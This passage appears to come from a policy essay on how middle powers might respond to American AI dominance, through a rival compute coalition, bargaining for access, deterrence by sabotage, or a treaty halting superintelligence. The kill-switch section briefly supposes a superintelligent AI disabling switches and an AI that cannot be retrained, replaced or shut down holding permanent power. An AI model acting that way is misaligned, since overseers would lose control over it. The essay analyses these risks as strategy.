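The owners of these inputs don't act as a bloc, even within Europe. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to build secure AI supply chains with friendly countries. Britain signed the founding declaration, while the Netherlands attended the launch but didn't sign at the time. One declaration is weak evidence, but countries that disagree about joining an American supply chain seem unlikely to agree to cut America off.

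### Building a rival together

Middle powers could also pool their resources to develop leading AI models. In a blueprint published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues call the potential members "bridge powers", countries with significant AI talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Leicht describes a more expensive version.

| | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
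| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Bridge powers, with no fixed list | The EU, Canada and Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later |
| Computing power | Existing and planned centers, including five EU sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class over four years |
| Cost | By 2028, about $21 billion for a leading cluster and $6.6 billion for a leading training run | About $500 billion over four years |

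Abecassis and colleagues give the price of only one cluster and one training run, and they note that a leading company may pay for several of each in a year. Leicht tries to count everything a company at the frontier needs. That estimate includes $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centers, about $65 billion for staff, and another $80 billion for lower electricity prices, payments to regions that host data centers, and similar ways to keep voters from turning against the project.

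They also disagree about whether a coalition can manage with less computing power. Abecassis and colleagues hope that better methods and a narrower focus will make up for the shortfall, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed to some extent. Leicht thinks a company with more computing power would probably find any breakthrough first. This is a serious problem for the blueprint, because the five EU sites would have about 500,000 chips between them, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

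Even Leicht's project would end up with a small share of the world's computing power. If a Blackwell-class chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, the project's 3 million chips would equal 7.5 million H100s, more than a third of the world total of 20 million. But if that total merely doubled every year, it would reach 320 million in four years, and the project would have a little over 2 percent.

The project could still succeed despite this, because it only has to keep up with the best company, not the entire United States. Leicht sized it to match the planned expansion of one major American lab and guesses that it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. Getting electricity might take much of that time. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins et al. found that the time it takes to get power affects data center investment more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

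The project's greatest weakness is that it needs American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their plan assumes continued access to them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition threatens to withhold EUV machines and raw materials if the US government blocks the sales. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project, since it needs both the customers and the supplies. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet. It depends partly on American officials thinking the project will fail, so the project becomes less safe as it looks more successful.

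Getting countries to contribute is a smaller obstacle than the price makes it seem. $125 billion a year would be about 0.5 percent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is about $25 trillion. Countries also have a selfish reason to pay, because members can keep outsiders from using the model and, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest, could tie licensing rights to what each country puts in.

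Leicht worries more about cohesion. The United States could offer a member huge data center investments and an exemption from export controls in exchange for leaving, so Leicht starts with a small group and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would be reliable members. Members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance and lose their stake if they left, like the deposits that protect a coalition against bribery. But the EU is itself a coalition of 27 governments with different interests. If Canada left, the other members might be able to replace its money, but no one could replace the EU's, which would be by far the largest share.

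If the coalition succeeded, it would pose a different danger because it would own one of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold the technology from others. That may protect the members from one another, but countries outside the coalition would have no vote.

Leicht ultimately doubts that governments will pay for any of this: "In the real world, none of this will happen."

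### Access and leverage instead

Forethought, a research organization, thinks middle powers would struggle to catch up with the United States and should bargain for access to its AI instead. Leicht also prefers this approach as long as the United States remains reliable enough. Forethought suggests hosting data centers in return for guaranteed access, investing in AI companies and becoming customers that those companies depend on.

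The proposal relies on competition between the superpowers. If the United States refused access and China offered it, middle powers would threaten to send their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. To make the threat believable, they would need a working relationship with China beforehand.

The strength of such a threat again depends on the resource. If the superpowers have 10 and 9 units of power, a country with 2 units can decide which is ahead. But the United States has 72 percent of computing power and China has 10 percent, so even the rest of the world combined couldn't put China ahead by changing sides. Taiwan or the Netherlands could make a much stronger threat, because they could change how many chips each superpower gets in future. A country without a comparable role in chip production has little to bargain with except money, land and electricity.

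Allies may also lose access too late to respond. Forethought therefore suggests that they eventually demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centers if the United States breaks the deal. The threat of losing the data centers would discourage cheating, but only if a superintelligent AI couldn't find a way to disable the switches first.

As a backup, middle powers would press the United States to build its superintelligence so that it refuses to help dominate them. Forethought points out that for this commitment to be binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean giving the AI permanent military and political power. Other countries would also find it very hard to check that there was no way around the commitment.

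This approach is easy to start, because a country can make its own deal without waiting for others. But separate deals let the United States win over allies one at a time, as the monopolist does with exclusive contracts. The Toda Peace Institute's *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted* (2026) still favors using leverage with Washington, on the grounds that coalitions among middle powers would probably bring inertia and more chaos. The paper is about world politics in general, but its warning seems at least as relevant to AI, where a coalition may have little time.

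### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states can block a rival's bid for AI dominance without forming an alliance. They write that a state can sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. Because each superpower knows this, it should hesitate to make such a bid. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

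One capable rival might be strong enough to block the leading power. A superpower about to lose everything also has reason to act even if no other state contributes, and a coalition with one member can't break up.

Sabotage has to work every time. Suppose the leader makes five attempts to cross the threshold, and a rival has a 70 percent chance of stopping each one. The rival then has only a 17 percent chance of stopping all five. If two rivals try independently, the chance rises to 62 percent, and with three it is 87 percent. So even this plan benefits from more members. In practice the rivals' chances wouldn't be independent, because a leader that has learned to hide its project from one rival has probably hidden it from the others as well.

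The threat also requires rivals to know how far the leader has progressed. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts that rivals are likely to attack if they can see clearly that they are about to lose, which could cause a highly destructive war between superpowers, but they may not act at all if they can't see it. Middle powers with nuclear weapons have an even blunter threat, but a superpower might well not believe it because their red lines would be vague and they couldn't carry it out in small steps.

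### A coalition with both superpowers

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks deterrence won't be enough, because some governments and companies may want superintelligence badly enough to accept any risk. The team's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available. The United States and China would probably lead the agreement. The middle-power coalition is meant to complement such an agreement by pressing countries to join it.

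This coalition has to stop anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including its own members. Countries outside the agreement could face sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* says that if other methods fail, states would have the right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

This coalition is by far the strongest. The two superpowers have about 82 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022, and they could put pressure on nearly every chip supplier. But that share isn't enough by itself, because a secret project may need only a small part of the remaining 18 percent. A few expert researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement could make such a project much more dangerous, so the coalition also has to track people and research.

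Both superpowers are pivotal, which gives each a good reason to contribute if it believes the threat is real. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares them to rivals who united against a common enemy. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, the Western powers allied with the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI also notes that the United States spent more than 40 percent of its GDP on the Second World War at the war's peak, so states can spend heavily when they are frightened enough.

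These examples show that bitter rivals can cooperate, but MIRI chose them because the coalitions formed, so they don't show how often rivals fail to cooperate. The Persian army was also a visible threat, whereas a government may doubt that superintelligence is near, or think it can control such a system, and so may regard the halt as a trick to keep it behind. MIRI expects the threat to become clearer over time but accepts that this might happen too late.

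The same examples give less reason to expect that a coalition would hold together. The Holy League of 1571 fell apart within two years, when Venice made a separate peace with the Ottoman Empire. China's Nationalists and Communists resumed their civil war after Japan's defeat. By MIRI's dates, none of its seven coalitions lasted longer than ten years, while the halt might have to last for decades. If each superpower had a 3 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that both were still members would be 54 percent after ten years and 30 percent after twenty.
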